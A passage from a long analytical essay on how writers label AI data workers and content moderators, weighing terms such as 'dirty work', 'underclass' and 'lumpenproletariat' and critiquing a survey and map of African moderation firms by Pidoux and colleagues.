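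Roberts attributes such rules largely to money. Sensational videos attract viewers, and platforms sell advertising alongside them. A company therefore risks losing users if it removes too much and damaging its reputation if it removes too little, and moderators have to apply the resulting compromise.

### Why disturbing material goes to people with less power

Supporters of the label can use it to explain why some workers see far more difficult videos than others. MegaTech's policy team saw one occasionally and treated it as a question of principle, while the moderators below them saw the whole queue. Surgeons and orderlies have a similar relationship, in that both deal with blood but surgeons get much more credit for it.

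Ashforth and Kreiner point out that economic development has also led richer countries to outsource noxious and dangerous occupations to poorer ones, which sharpens the line between a clean "us" and a dirty "them". Jacobin's *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew* (2019) describes the part of Metro Manila where Roberts interviewed a group of moderators in a coffee shop. Nearby stand three cast-iron figures of office workers, with headsets and briefcases but no visible sign that their work is dirty. The article notes that moderation falls to people like them.

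It seems likely that low wages determine which country gets data work, while the work's repellent nature helps to explain why firms are vague about it and why people with better options don't do it. American companies also send call-centre work to Manila and Nairobi, and cost is enough to explain that without stigma. The vagueness is harder to explain by cost. Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, reports that James Oyange, known as Mojez, was 25 when he went to a Nairobi office expecting a customer service job at a call centre, and that he found out what the job was only after he had started. An employer with nothing unpleasant to hide would have had little reason to leave him with that impression.

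### Hazard pay and psychological care

The label "dirty" also has a practical use because, unlike "invisible", it at least indicates that the work exposes people to something. Moderators have complained in open letters about high targets, insufficient counselling and the lack of hazard pay. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderation is what a 21st century hazardous job looks like*, the sociologist and computer scientist Milagros Miceli compares moderation to coal mining and says that in six years of research she has not met a moderator without mental health problems connected to the job. The moderators she has met may not be typical, but smaller studies also give reason for concern. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, interviewed 11 commercial moderators who had to view child sexual abuse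 material and found a range of psychological symptoms.

Miceli's comparison suggests that "dangerous" fits some of these claims better than "dirty". Coal miners can demand extra pay because mining is dangerous, whether or not anyone looks down on them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* treats stigma as the main difference between dirty and dangerous work, so a moderator who wants hazard pay, or who goes to court over a psychological injury, needs to prove the danger, and proof of stigma wouldn't add much.

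Stigma and disgust matter more to the kind of care that moderators need. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, many moderators with access to a mental health professional weren't comfortable seeing one, partly because they feared traumatizing the professional with what they had seen. Some contractors didn't have adequate health insurance, and one had to ask the company's full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist. The research that linked talking to colleagues with lower distress found no significant link for using mental health services. An employer who sees the problem only as a hazard might buy more counselling sessions, while one who has read Hughes might also give moderators paid time together and let them talk about the job outside the office, which confidentiality agreements often prevent.

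### Pride

Moderators are not necessarily ashamed of their work, since people can take pride in a job they would not want for their children. Schneewind cites American butchers in the mid-twentieth century who were proud of their strength, skill and ability to stand the cold of the meat locker, but hoped their sons would do something else. Švagan (2024), in *Bad jobs*, describes a study of cleaners in which almost three quarters were proud of their work.

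Research on moderators suggests that their pride depends on how other people treat them. *Interpretation Makes All the Difference*, based on interviews with TikTok moderators and public materials, examines how moderators deal with ambiguity in their roles by working out an identity for themselves. At another company, whose moderation team grew very fast during the pandemic, moderators' stamina depended on autonomy, support from peers, financial security and respect from the rest of the company. Acknowledging the importance of the job also seems to improve moderators' well-being, as it does for police officers. This fits Ashforth and Kreiner's theory, but it also gives employers the cheap option of telling moderators that they are heroes without changing their quotas.

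### Janitors and cleanup crews

Cleaning is the most common image for this kind of work. Jacobin's headline calls moderators a "cleanup crew", and other writers have called these workers janitors, cleaners and custodians. Lilly Irani, whose research on Mechanical Turk showed how clients benefit from hiding workers, titled a 2015 essay *Justice for "Data Janitors"*. The title recalls Justice for Janitors, a campaign that organised cleaners in American office buildings.

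The best thing about the title "Justice for 'Data Janitors'" is its echo of the Justice for Janitors campaign. It compares data workers to janitors, who were also overlooked and organised anyway. Calling that comparison insulting to data workers assumes there is something wrong with being a janitor. The title also puts "justice" first, so readers think about what the janitors are owed before they think about dirt.

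Cleaning is a misleading description of moderation, though, because it implies that the worker merely removes obvious dirt. Roberts argues that moderators act as gatekeepers and adjudicators whose decisions shape what a platform is like. They have to consider what a post means where it was made and where people will see it, and whether the company's policy allows it. They may have to sit through a long video to find a few seconds of hate speech. In 2011 Hillary Adams posted a video of her father, a judge, savagely beating her when she was a teenager. It seemed to break several of YouTube's rules, but removing it would have taken down evidence of abuse. It stayed up after millions of people had watched it, and Roberts infers that somebody in moderation was on her side.

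Writers have also compared people who do this work to judges, governors and reluctant sheriffs. These comparisons imply a mandate that front-line moderators mostly lack. Moderators' work is more like a judge's than a janitor's, but they have roughly a janitor's rank.

### From dirty work to dirty people

The most serious objection is that a word for a task can become a word for the person who does it. Ashforth and Kreiner describe a loop in which marginalized groups get marginalized work, and other people then take the work as proof that the group is dirty. They add that people assume everyone chooses their occupation freely, and so blame workers in low-prestige jobs for choosing badly. Schneewind objects to calling any occupation dirty as a whole. She thinks the point of Hughes's idea was to find the dirty work in every occupation, such as grading for professors.

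Stigma can follow a person from one job to the next. *'Dirty job' stigma costs workers $100K in earnings over career lifetime* (Alsup, 2026) reports three studies by the management researchers Junhui Yang, Brian Swider and Yanran Fang. People who had held jobs such as meatpacker, prison guard or debt collector earned an average of 7 percent less a year in their later jobs than people without such a history. That gap could partly reflect other differences between the two groups. A study of 300 managers accounts for such differences better because it compared equally qualified candidates. Managers rated candidates who had done dirty work as a poorer fit, were less likely to recommend interviewing them, and offered them $1,877 less on average. In one of the studies, 53 percent of workers had concealed or misrepresented their past.

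These findings concern the United States and are not specific to data workers. The managers were reacting to job histories, not to the phrase "dirty work", so the findings are not evidence against using it. Meatpackers would face the same prejudice if Hughes had never written about dirty work. Content moderators are in a different position because many employers have no settled opinion of their job. A hiring manager in Nairobi who first learns of data annotation from an article about dirty work may become prejudiced against people who have done it. The label could plausibly do harm in this way, but that remains a guess.

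Junhui Yang and colleagues recommend that workers tell employers about the skills their old jobs required. That is hard for moderators whose contracts forbid them to describe the job. Omar, a moderator who has worked at the outsourcing firm Telus since 2017, contributed to Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that publishes data workers' accounts of their workplaces. He wants moderation to be officially recognized as an occupation, so that years of it don't leave a gap in a CV.

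Occupations have shed this kind of stigma before. Ashforth and Kreiner summarise a comparison of American cosmetic surgeons and tattooists in the twentieth century. The surgeons set up credentialing bodies, standardised their practices and allied themselves with the American Medical Association. The tattooists accepted state regulation, improved hygiene, trained apprentices and started to call themselves "tattoo artists" who worked in "studios". The surgeons, who organised more centrally, were more successful. The new names came with new standards, so it is impossible to tell how much the names achieved, but neither group tried to raise its standing by insisting that its work was dirty.

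Supporters of the label can still say that it is meant for a different audience. *A Day in Their Shoes* (2025), a study that uses interactive fiction to reduce prejudice against dirty workers, treats stigma as a process in which people label, stereotype and exclude others. If that is right, somebody has to describe the process before anyone can interrupt it. In Hughes's sense, "dirty work" also places blame on the people who passed the task down, though this is much easier for a sociologist to explain in a chapter than in a headline.

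### "Our digital dirty work"

Cockerell's article appeared in the online magazine Coda Story in March 2025. Its headline, "In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work", shows both the best and the worst of the label. The word "our" fits Hughes's idea of dirty work because it makes the reader responsible. The article's comparison of moderation to slaughterhouses does the same. The saying goes that people would stop eating meat if slaughterhouses had glass walls, and Cockerell suggests that people might likewise stop using the platforms if they knew what moderators had to watch.

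The rest of the headline departs from Hughes, who asked which tasks in a job its workers found degrading. It classifies the whole job as dirty and places it in a slum. "They" and "our" also separate the people who do dirty work from the people who read about it. The article itself is more careful. Mojez worked in a high-rise. He told Cockerell that "development should not mean servitude", and he is trying to organise a union of digital workers, which someone who saw only the headline would not learn.

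The article also covers Mercy Chimwani, whom an outsourcing firm hired to help train AI. She lives with her children, mother and sister in one room of a half-built house that has no electricity and lets in the rain. Her poverty is a good reason to write about her, but it doesn't make her job dirty in any of Ashforth and Kreiner's three senses. When a headline uses one phrase for both moderation and AI training, readers may assume that everyone in either job faces both the horror of moderation and poverty like Chimwani's.

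### Does the label fit image labelling?

Drawing boxes around cyclists all day is dull, but it involves no gore, and hardly anyone would call it immoral. The only taint that might apply is social, on the ground that the annotator is in a servile position toward the client. That would make almost any subordinate service job dirty, including a waiter's. *Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work* does extend the concept beyond intensely stigmatized occupations to a broader range of work, so image labelling might qualify as a mild case, though that would give little support to a claim for hazard pay.

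Researchers who study harm to moderators have treated data labelling as clean work by comparison. The second study in *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared moderators in the United States with technology support workers, 45 people in all. The support group included data labellers, because people in that group did not expect to see large volumes of graphic content every day. The researchers predicted that the moderators would have more post-traumatic stress, depression and substance use.

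The line between the two jobs is less clear in Nairobi, as Ephantus Kanyugi's account of outlining wounds shows. Moderators also see plenty of harmless material. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* describes them reviewing ordinary spam alongside violence and abuse, with about 10 to 30 seconds for each decision. A rule that gave psychological care only to "content moderators" would leave out Kanyugi, so exposure to graphic material is a better guide than job title to who should be covered.

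Hughes's original idea fits image labelling better than the three taints do, because it doesn't require actual dirt. Schneewind tells of Chinese government statisticians in the late 1950s who preferred research and supervision to collecting the data their research needed. The director of the State Statistics Bureau complained that they were destroying the foundations of their own work, but they kept avoiding data collection. Many AI engineers appear to feel the same way about labelling, which they treat as dirty work and pass down to others.

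Workers whose jobs are called dirty work may not agree with the label. An annotator may enjoy drawing a difficult outline accurately but resent the unpaid qualifying test or the wait for tasks at three in the morning. Similarly, the janitors Gold studied minded the interruptions as much as the garbage.

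## The case for "underclass", "lumpenproletariat" and other class labels

Even an annotator whose work carries no stigma may have no contract, no sick pay and no idea whether there will be tasks tomorrow. Writers who use class labels try to explain this insecurity by asking where data workers stand in the economy and why anyone accepts such terms. Their answers differ a good deal. An underclass is outside the ordinary economy, whereas a working class is inside it and can, at least in theory, stop it by striking.

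### The history of "underclass"

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into American debate with *Challenge to Affluence* (1963). He meant people whom economic change had left unemployed, unemployable or underemployed. As employers demanded more education, people without it fell out of the labour market, and their children were likely to follow them. Myrdal blamed the economy and wanted the government to expand employment and spend more on schooling.

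By the 1980s American journalists were using "underclass" mainly for poor Black residents of inner cities, often because of behaviour such as crime or having children outside marriage. The sociologist William Julius Wilson tried to bring the discussion back to jobs in *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987). In Wilson's account, factories left the cities and so did middle-class Black families. Few adults in the neighbourhoods those families left had steady work, and young people there knew hardly anyone who could help them find a job.

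Herbert Gans, another sociologist, argued in *The War Against the Poor* (1995) that the word should be abandoned because it had become a way of calling poor people undeserving and lumped together people who had little in common. Wilson had already partly conceded the point in 1990, when, as president of the American Sociological Association, he announced that he would say "ghetto poor" instead. Loïc Wacquant, who had once worked with Wilson, went further in *The Invention of the "Underclass"* (2022), arguing that journalists, policy experts and academics had largely made the group up by repeating one another, and had drawn attention away from what the state and the economy had done to these neighbourhoods.

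Myrdal and Wilson both used "underclass" to blame the economy for poverty, but neither could stop others from using it to blame the poor. Calling data workers an underclass runs the same risk, at least with American readers. The label is also awkward because the people Wilson described had no steady work, while data workers are by definition paid to work.

### "A vast tasker underclass"

The best-known use of "underclass" for data workers is in the subtitle of *Ghost Work*, "How to Stop Silicon Valley from Building a New Global Underclass". Gray and Suri use it to warn of an outcome they think people can still prevent. In a 2019 interview with The Verge, *How Silicon Valley’s successes are fueled by an underclass of ‘ghost workers’*, Gray said the workers "are all of us". She said many had been to college, often as the first in their families, but didn't know people who could get them a full-time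 job.

Gray divided the workers by how much they rely on the platforms. The roughly 10 to 15 percent who are "always on" do most of the tasks and piece together something like a full-time salary. "Regulars" fit tasks around caring for relatives, studying or some other project, and a large number of people try one or two tasks and leave. She stressed that she was describing working conditions, not a type of work, and that anybody's job could end up with the same conditions. An underclass that anyone might join is very different from the one in Wilson's isolated neighbourhoods. Gray's main remedy was also universal, a baseline of benefits such as health care for everyone of working age, whatever their contract.

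The interview's headline presented the warning as fact, as if the underclass already existed and was fuelling Silicon Valley. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where Gray was a fellow, repeated the headline in a notice. The title of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Robots are Coming, but We'll Still Have a Global Digital Underclass* makes the situation sound permanent, although the article calls for stronger organising rights and a new social contract. Many more people see a headline than read an interview, so Gray's qualifications probably reached only a minority of those who saw the word "underclass".

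Four years later, New York magazine and The Verge jointly published *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023), a long report on annotators around the world. Its subtitle includes the words "a vast tasker underclass is emerging". "Tasker" is the workers' own word. They rarely called what they did work, perhaps because it came without a schedule or colleagues. Kenyans on Remotasks had at first averaged about $5 to $10 an hour, but by early 2023 the ones Dzieza interviewed were making $1 to $3 an hour when tasks were available.

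Other people in the report are hard to place in an underclass. A Kenyan graduate whom Dzieza calls Joe ran training camps for Remotasks until the company closed them. He then rented an office in Nairobi and found his own clients, including a construction company that wanted its blueprints annotated. Work came in so irregularly that he went from two full-time employees to one. Joe's position is precarious, but he is a small businessman with a payroll. Another annotator, Lewis, often made around $30 an hour devising ways to trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice, and found it "satisfying and stimulating". *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a newspaper report on almost 2,000 "super raters" who check Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic. Most live in the United States, and their pay starts at $21 an hour. They complain, as professionals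 do, that their expertise is worth more.

The best defence of "underclass" is that data workers lack the protections of employment even when they have plenty of work. In a 2017 International Labour Organization (ILO) survey of platform workers in 75 countries, only about 16 percent of those who depended mainly on such work had a pension or retirement plan, compared with 44 percent of those who did it on the side. But "unprotected" would describe data workers accurately without suggesting that something is wrong with them.

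### Marx and the lumpenproletariat

"Lumpenproletariat" was an insult from the start. *Lumpen* is German for rags, and a *Lump* is a scoundrel. Karl Marx used the word most in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), his account of how Napoleon's nephew overthrew the French republic. He applied it to a Parisian crowd of discharged soldiers, former convicts, pickpockets, brothel keepers, organ grinders, ragpickers and some ruined aristocrats. Bonaparte enrolled them in a supposed charity, the Society of December 10, and they cheered him in public and beat up republicans. Marx thought such people lived off the labour of others and would serve whoever paid them. He did not expect them to join the workers' movement.

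Later revolutionaries reversed this judgment. In *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961), written during Algeria's war of independence, Frantz Fanon used the word for peasants who had lost their land and moved to shanty towns around the colonial cities, where they found no jobs. He considered them one of the most radical forces in a colonised country, but warned that the colonial army would recruit them if the independence movement neglected them. The Black Panthers in the United States took up the idea, so a writer who called data workers a lumpenproletariat today might intend it as praise.

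Pidoux and colleagues object to the term and put it in quotation marks, but they cite nobody who has applied it to data workers, and it is hard to find anyone who has. They may be objecting to a view that few people hold, or to something that union members have heard in conversation.

Marx's definition of the lumpenproletariat fits data workers poorly. An annotator who is paid a few cents per image earns piece rates, which Marx treats in *Capital* as another form of wage. He usually contrasted the lumpenproletariat with the proletariat, people who live by selling their labour. In *Avec l'intelligence artificielle, le travail devient plus volatil, plus précaire*, Janselme introduces an interview with the prominent sociologist Antonio Casilli by reporting Casilli's view that the people behind AI are today's "new proletarians".

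### Surplus population

The more serious Marxist argument concerns what Marx called the surplus population. In *Capital*, he argued that capitalism regularly produces more workers than it needs at a given moment, which keeps wages down because employers can always find replacements. This population includes people who have work, as long as that work is very irregular. Marx mentioned the lumpenproletariat separately, at the bottom of society. Data workers can therefore belong to the surplus population and still count as workers.

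*The Conditions of the Global Digital Working Class* (Azhar, 2020) develops this argument from Friedrich Engels's 1845 book on English factory workers. Engels thought machinery harmed workers partly by making them compete with more people. His main example was Irish immigrants, who had little to lose at home and accepted the lowest wages in England. Microwork platforms create the same kind of competition without emigration. They let clients choose workers by country, and on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2017, Americans averaged $8.51 for an hour of paid work and Indians $3.40. Engels also compared contracts to a law that the factory owner writes alone. Azhar sees a modern version in the user agreement that makes each worker an independent contractor.

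Azhar argues that people put up with this because they have no better options. He says that unemployment immediately precedes crowdwork in an overwhelming number of cases, but his figures, from the ILO's survey, don't support that. Just over 30 percent of the workers had been unemployed before they started, while 55 percent had been regular employees.

The survey does support a milder version of the claim. About 48 percent of the workers had no other employment, roughly two thirds said they needed the money for basic needs, and almost nine in ten wanted more work than they had, including 98 percent of those in Africa. Azhar traces the supply of such workers to the financial crash of 2007 and 2008. That seems more plausible for Americans than for Kenyans or Indians, who were short of jobs long before the crash.

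Azhar uses the term "working class" throughout. He points out that Engels broke with earlier socialists because they had seen workers merely as a "suffering mass", while Engels thought workers could change their own situation. On this view, a label that describes workers only by their suffering would conflict with Marxism as well as being bad publicity.

Phil Jones's *Work Without the Worker* (2021) is more pessimistic. It describes microworkers as "surplus humanity", a phrase Jones takes from the Marxist writers Aaron Benanav and John Clegg. He starts with the people who do the work, such as a refugee in Kenya's Dadaab camp, a prisoner in Finland and a jobless worker in the American Rust Belt. He argues that they will label images for almost nothing because the economy has no steady work for them.

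The platforms then keep workers apart by preventing them from messaging one another or viewing one another's profiles. Jones thinks this is meant to discourage militancy and, above all, to stop a workforce from forming. Workers also don't know what they are making. A tailor in Bangladesh may not know which company will sell a shirt, but at least knows that it is a shirt. When Google used a microwork platform to label drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven, workers identified buildings and vehicles without knowing that they were helping the military.

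Jones concludes that the data these workers produce trains machines to do other people's jobs, and perhaps their own, so their work enlarges the surplus population they belong to. This would explain why the workers' position might get worse even as the AI industry grows.

Jones may be wrong about the platforms' motives, since they could have left out a messaging service because clients didn't need one. The effect is similar either way, but workers have found ways around it. Victor, a Kenyan annotator in Dzieza's report, belongs to WhatsApp groups where people announce good tasks, and when he works out a difficult one he starts a video call to teach the others. Bodie (2019) notes in *Ghosts in the Shell* that the workers in Gray and Suri's research also talked to one another, collaborated and helped newcomers. This cooperation makes them a workforce, even though it falls short of a strike.

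His view of the supply of labour is better supported. Platforms recruited annotators in Venezuela during its economic collapse, and by the time of a Pulitzer Center report, some were looking for even cheaper workers in other countries. The claim about automation is harder to judge, because individual jobs do disappear as Jones expects, but the occupation as a whole may not. According to Longreads, the number of people doing data work may continue to rise, but any particular gig will last only until machines can imitate it. Specialists, too, eventually run out of skills to sell.

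### Huws's cybertariat

The British labour researcher Ursula Huws offers a less gloomy alternative in her essay "The Making of a Cybertariat?" (2001). The essay predates Mechanical Turk, and she had in mind people such as data-entry clerks and call-centre workers. She argued, against commentators who called the new economy weightless, that real people in real places were processing the information, that they sold their labour like other workers, and that they might come to see themselves as a class. Her title has a question mark because she wasn't sure they would.

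Her idea, applied to data workers, puts them at the centre of production, because an AI company needs the data labels they produce as a car company needs steel. Sonam Jindal of the nonprofit Partnership on AI made much the same point to Dzieza, saying that the industry treats annotation as a passing inconvenience when it is infrastructure, and that people should value these as real jobs.

Huws also acknowledged that the workers are easy to replace. Employers everywhere use the same few kinds of software, so someone who learns it can move easily between companies and industries, but employers can also easily find someone else who knows it. This makes professional status harder for data workers to achieve.

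Jones and Huws disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. The AI industry can depend heavily on annotators as a group without depending on any one of them, so the work can be important, as Huws argues, even if the individual worker is weak, as Jones argues. Their bargaining power then depends largely on whether they can act together at the right moment. Dzieza's sources say that engineers want huge amounts of annotation as fast as possible before a launch, and a stoppage in those weeks could be very expensive for the client. But workers who don't know the client's name don't know the launch date either. Secrecy about clients therefore weakens data workers as a class, in addition to its effect on their CVs.

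The size of this potential power is also in dispute. In 2023 Alexandr Wang, then the head of the annotation company Scale AI, predicted that AI laboratories would soon spend as many billions on human data as on computing power. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that they would need less data as AI improved. Neither was a neutral forecaster, because Wang's company sold data and Altman's bought it.

### Employment, education and organising

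Whether these labels fit depends first on how regularly data workers are employed. Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 of them, mostly moderators in Kenya. Of the 63 who described their contracts, about a third had contracts of six to twelve months, nearly a quarter had contracts of less than three months, and seven had none. But of the 55 who answered a question about renewals, 20 had their contracts renewed at least three times, and most respondents worked more than eight hours a day. Someone who works nine-hour days on a fourth consecutive short contract is doing regular wage labour under temporary terms, so "lumpenproletariat" is the wrong label for them. "Surplus population" describes their insecurity but not their long hours.

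Sixty-seven of the 81 respondents were unemployed when they filled in the questionnaire. That might support Jones, but the researchers suggest that former employees are more willing to talk, and the union distributed the survey through its own network.

Platform workers are further from regular employment. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), outsourcing firms and call centres recruit some data workers, but most work through microwork platforms as independent "work providers". The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky, quoted in Omnia's *‘Never Again’* (2024), sees traditional outsourcing companies organising more of this work and creating "more deeply embedded employment relationships". If he is right, "surplus population" will describe fewer data workers over time and "working class" will describe more.

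Myrdal's underclass lacked schooling, but all five union members who helped to write the paper by Pidoux and colleagues have degrees, in subjects that include psychology and international relations. Their education counts strongly against using "underclass" in Myrdal's sense. It doesn't refute Azhar or Jones, because an economy can also fail to employ its graduates.

Data workers' record of organising is the best argument against "lumpenproletariat" in Marx's sense. Besides the African Content Moderators Union, Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* mentions a global trade union alliance of moderators. Joan Kinyua, the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, said in an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that the African Tech Workers Movement brings together data labellers, moderators, Uber drivers and delivery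 workers because they have some of the same problems with platforms. The movement is roughly what Huws hoped for, in that people with different jobs recognise a common position.

The workers' strength is easy to exaggerate. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 52 of 63 respondents listed fear of reprisal for speaking up among their problems. Employers have blacklisted several of the moderators' spokespeople, and at least three of them have no stable job. In the Jacobin interview *Microworkers are “Disempowered to a Degree Previously Unseen in Capitalist History”*, Jones is right that it is very difficult to organise people whose workplace is a website, but the headline is hard to defend as history because capitalism has included slavery and indenture.

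Some Marxists would settle the question of class by asking the workers. Data Workers' Inquiry has published an essay by Laurenz Sachenbacher that presents the project as a study of "class composition", meaning how a job unites or divides workers and what they can then do about it. Data workers from 13 countries carry out the research themselves. They may well reach different conclusions in different places, since a moderator in a Nairobi office and a student who labels images between lectures work in the same industry but have little else in common.

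### Impact sourcing

Companies can make use of the needy poor too. In "impact sourcing", an outsourcing firm deliberately hires people from disadvantaged backgrounds and offers clients a chance to reduce poverty by buying its services. Sama, a pioneer of this model, calls itself an "ethical AI company". Brailsford's *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited* describes a firm with 2,000 to 4,000 workers in four East African offices whose purpose was to provide "work, rather than aid". Some academics have been even more enthusiastic, and Azhar quotes a 2014 article that called crowdwork a "silver bullet" for development.

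This image helps the vendor because clients can buy data labels and feel they are doing good at no extra cost. It also changes how people judge the wage. If a worker would otherwise have had nothing, two dollars an hour looks generous and asking for four looks ungrateful. A firm that supplied accountants would be unlikely to advertise how poor they had been before it hired them, because clients would wonder whether they were competent. Advertising an annotator's poverty makes sense only if the client believes that almost anyone can do the job.

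James Muldoon, Callum Cant and colleagues examined the model in *The Poverty of Ethical AI* (2025), using fieldwork at three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda and follow-up online interviews. Workers described low wages, insecure jobs, strict discipline and gender-based harassment. Muldoon and colleagues argue that a firm competing for clients will tend to sacrifice its social aims to its profit margins, even if its founders were sincere, unless organised workers, campaigners or regulators push back.

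The survey by Pidoux and colleagues partly supports them. Of the 15 people whose contracts lasted less than three months, 14 had worked for Sama. But about 70 percent of the sample had worked there, so Sama workers would be expected to make up most of this group, and all nine respondents who earned more than $500 a month had also worked there.

Defenders of impact sourcing can say that a poorly paid job may still be better than none, especially where almost every crowdworker wants more work. Interviews at one company cannot show what its employees would have earned elsewhere. But these points only support the firm's decision to hire them, and don't explain why someone who has labelled accurately for three years should still earn a wage that the company justifies by how poor she was when she arrived.

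Citing Muldoon's team, Pidoux and colleagues make the more hopeful point that conditions at outsourcing firms can improve when clients insist on it. A client that chose its vendor to help poor people may be easier to persuade than one that chose it for its low price.

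## The case that these labels weaken claims to skilled status

Impact sourcing encourages clients to think about how poor an annotator used to be rather than what she can do. Writers who want to help data workers may have the same effect if they describe them only as hidden, degraded or destitute. Pidoux and colleagues make this complaint in a paper first posted in December 2025 and published in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

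### The argument

Pidoux and colleagues start from the complaints of African Content Moderators Union members, who object to short contracts, low pay, secrecy and poor psychological care, but not to moderation itself. In *Big Tech's Success*, a magazine of moderators' own stories, the editors Mojez (James Oyange), Nerima Wako and Julia Kloiber report that moderators want the work to become a safe and fairly paid job.

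Data workers also want esteem for their competence, in Honneth's sense. An article about an invisible underclass could teach readers that a moderator in Nairobi is overlooked and poor without mentioning that she can tell a threat from a proverb in three languages. Readers would then have reason to pity her but no reason to think she is skilled. If her pay and rank depend partly on what people believe the job requires, the omission makes it harder for her to ask for more. That is why Pidoux and colleagues think such language "can inadvertently undermine" the workers' struggle for recognition.

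They support this with ideas from the French sociology of work, which distinguishes qualification from competence. Qualification is a quality that other people attribute to a worker. It ranks the worker in a hierarchy and helps determine pay. Competence is a capacity that others recognise in the person, which makes it easier for workers to plan a career around what they can do. Both depend on other people's judgment, so a moderator with a psychology degree can still count as unqualified at an outsourcing firm.

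Pidoux and colleagues also use Geneviève Latreille's 1980 study of new trades in France to explain how a post becomes an occupation. The post needs specific training, recognition by others, and a group formed by the people who do the work. The union is an attempt to form that group. Training is mostly missing, since the union members on the project never received a clear job description or training suited to their tasks. Labels can affect recognition, but changing them wouldn't provide the training.

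### Research with the union

The project began when a member of the union met the director of PersonalData.IO, a Swiss data-rights organisation, at a forum of data workers in the European Parliament. The two organisations designed the research jointly, agreed how to divide the grant, and worked together from August 2024 to March 2025. Five of the paper's eight authors are on the union's steering committee. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi had moderated Facebook for four years. Mophat Okinyi had labelled data for ChatGPT and then checked other people's work as a quality analyst.

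The union took part to find out where else people were doing this work, so that it could recruit them, and whether its leaders' experiences were typical. Researchers needed the moderators because outsourcing firms change their names and don't advertise what goes on in their offices. They made a map from company websites and what the moderators knew, then surveyed other workers. Everything happened online, sometimes during power cuts, and some union members had only a phone.

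This gave the researchers access that outsiders rarely get. It also meant people with a stake in the results helped design the questions and find the respondents. The sociologist Mariame Tighanimine, who took no part in collecting the data, joined later to give the analysis some distance.

### The survey

Eighty-one people completed the questionnaire. Seventy-eight were moderators, 18 of whom also labelled data, and the other three only labelled data. Many people skipped questions, so the number of respondents varies by question.

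| Question | Number who answered | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current employment | 81 | 67 out of work |
| Country | 66 | 62 in Kenya, 2 in Uganda, 2 in Ethiopia |
| Place of work | 67 | 37 only at the company's site, 27 partly from home, 3 fully remote |
| Contract length | 63 | About a third had 6 to 12 months, nearly a quarter had less than 3 months, 7 had no contract |
| Contract renewals | 55 | 20 renewed three or more times, 13 never renewed |
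| Contracted hours per day | 61 | 32 had 6 to 8 hours, 27 had more than 8 |
| Actual hours per day | 61 | 38 worked more than 8 |
| Monthly pay | 57 | 34 earned $251 to $500, 13 earned less |
| Problems at work | 63 | 56 named low pay, 54 emotional stress, 47 lack of psychological support, 42 strict confidentiality agreements, 40 unclear expectations |

Most respondents earned more than twice Kenya's minimum wage, which Pidoux and colleagues put at about $118 a month, but less than the national average of $590. That may well be low for skilled work, but Pidoux and colleagues don't compare it with pay for similarly demanding jobs in Nairobi, so we can't be sure.

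They go further and conclude that the qualities employers expect "bear no relation" to pay. The survey can't establish this because its questions covered contracts, hours, pay, problems and support, not skill. The most suggestive figures are for people who both moderated and labelled. Six of the 14 who gave their pay earned $250 a month or less, compared with 7 of the 43 who only moderated. Their most common contract was also shorter, at under three months. Doing a wider range of tasks doesn't seem to have helped them. But the numbers are tiny, and labelling projects may have been shorter or had smaller budgets.

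Pidoux and colleagues overstate one result. They write that 62 percent of respondents worked more than eight hours a day despite having shorter contracted hours. That figure refers to the 38 people in the table, only 12 of whom had contracts for six to eight hours. Almost all the others had contracts that already required more than eight, so for most of the 38, a union would have to fight the long day by negotiating different terms as well as by claiming unpaid overtime.

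The sample is also narrow. It relies heavily on Kenya, Sama and the union's own contacts, and many current employees were too afraid of reprisals to take part. The survey is good evidence that other former moderators in Nairobi shared the union leaders' complaints, which is what the union wanted to know, but it can't show much about moderators in Morocco or Nigeria.

### The map and its improbable workforces

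The map covers 17 firms that together operate in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. An earlier release, *DATA4MODS*, counted 78 outsourcing centres in 39 of 54 countries. Pidoux and colleagues place one firm, AfricaShore, in 36 countries, so the industry's reach depends heavily on what that firm does. In a business directory, AfricaShore describes itself as a platform for IT and outsourcing services and mentions neither moderation nor data labelling. It may offer both, but a company's presence in a country doesn't prove that anyone there reviews posts.

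The workforce figures are harder to believe. Pidoux and colleagues list 410,000 employees for "Teleperformance Nigeria", the number Teleperformance (2023) gave for its worldwide staff, in 91 countries. The company's web page *Africa* (TP, 2025) gives just over 50,000 in 11 African countries. The 82,000 listed for "Majorel Kenya" has the same problem, since Ammachchi, news editor of the trade publication Nearshore Americas, reports just over 80,000 for Majorel in around 45 countries. AfricaShore is listed with 3,047,956 employees, but its directory entry refers to "a network of 4 million professionals", presumably people it could find for a client rather than its own staff.

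Pidoux and colleagues warn that these figures are the companies' own estimates, but still use them to conclude that very large multinationals dominate the industry. That may be true, but the figures are not enough to establish it. They are also unsuitable for estimating how many Africans do data work, and a union that quoted them in a negotiation would make it easy for the employer to discredit the rest of the union's evidence.

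They also conclude that the work mostly flows from Africa to clients in Europe and North America, but they found client lists for only seven firms. The general pattern is plausible, though one of the seven, Realm Digital, works for Standard Bank, which is South African.

### Skills that contracts require but job titles leave out

Contracts are better evidence than the survey that employers use skills they don't acknowledge. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) obtained some contracts through the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The same five union leaders, all former employees of Teleperformance and Sama, sent requests. Both companies at first replied that only Kenyan law applied, but they have European operations and eventually handed over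 some of the data. Four of the workers received a contract or a letter of appointment.

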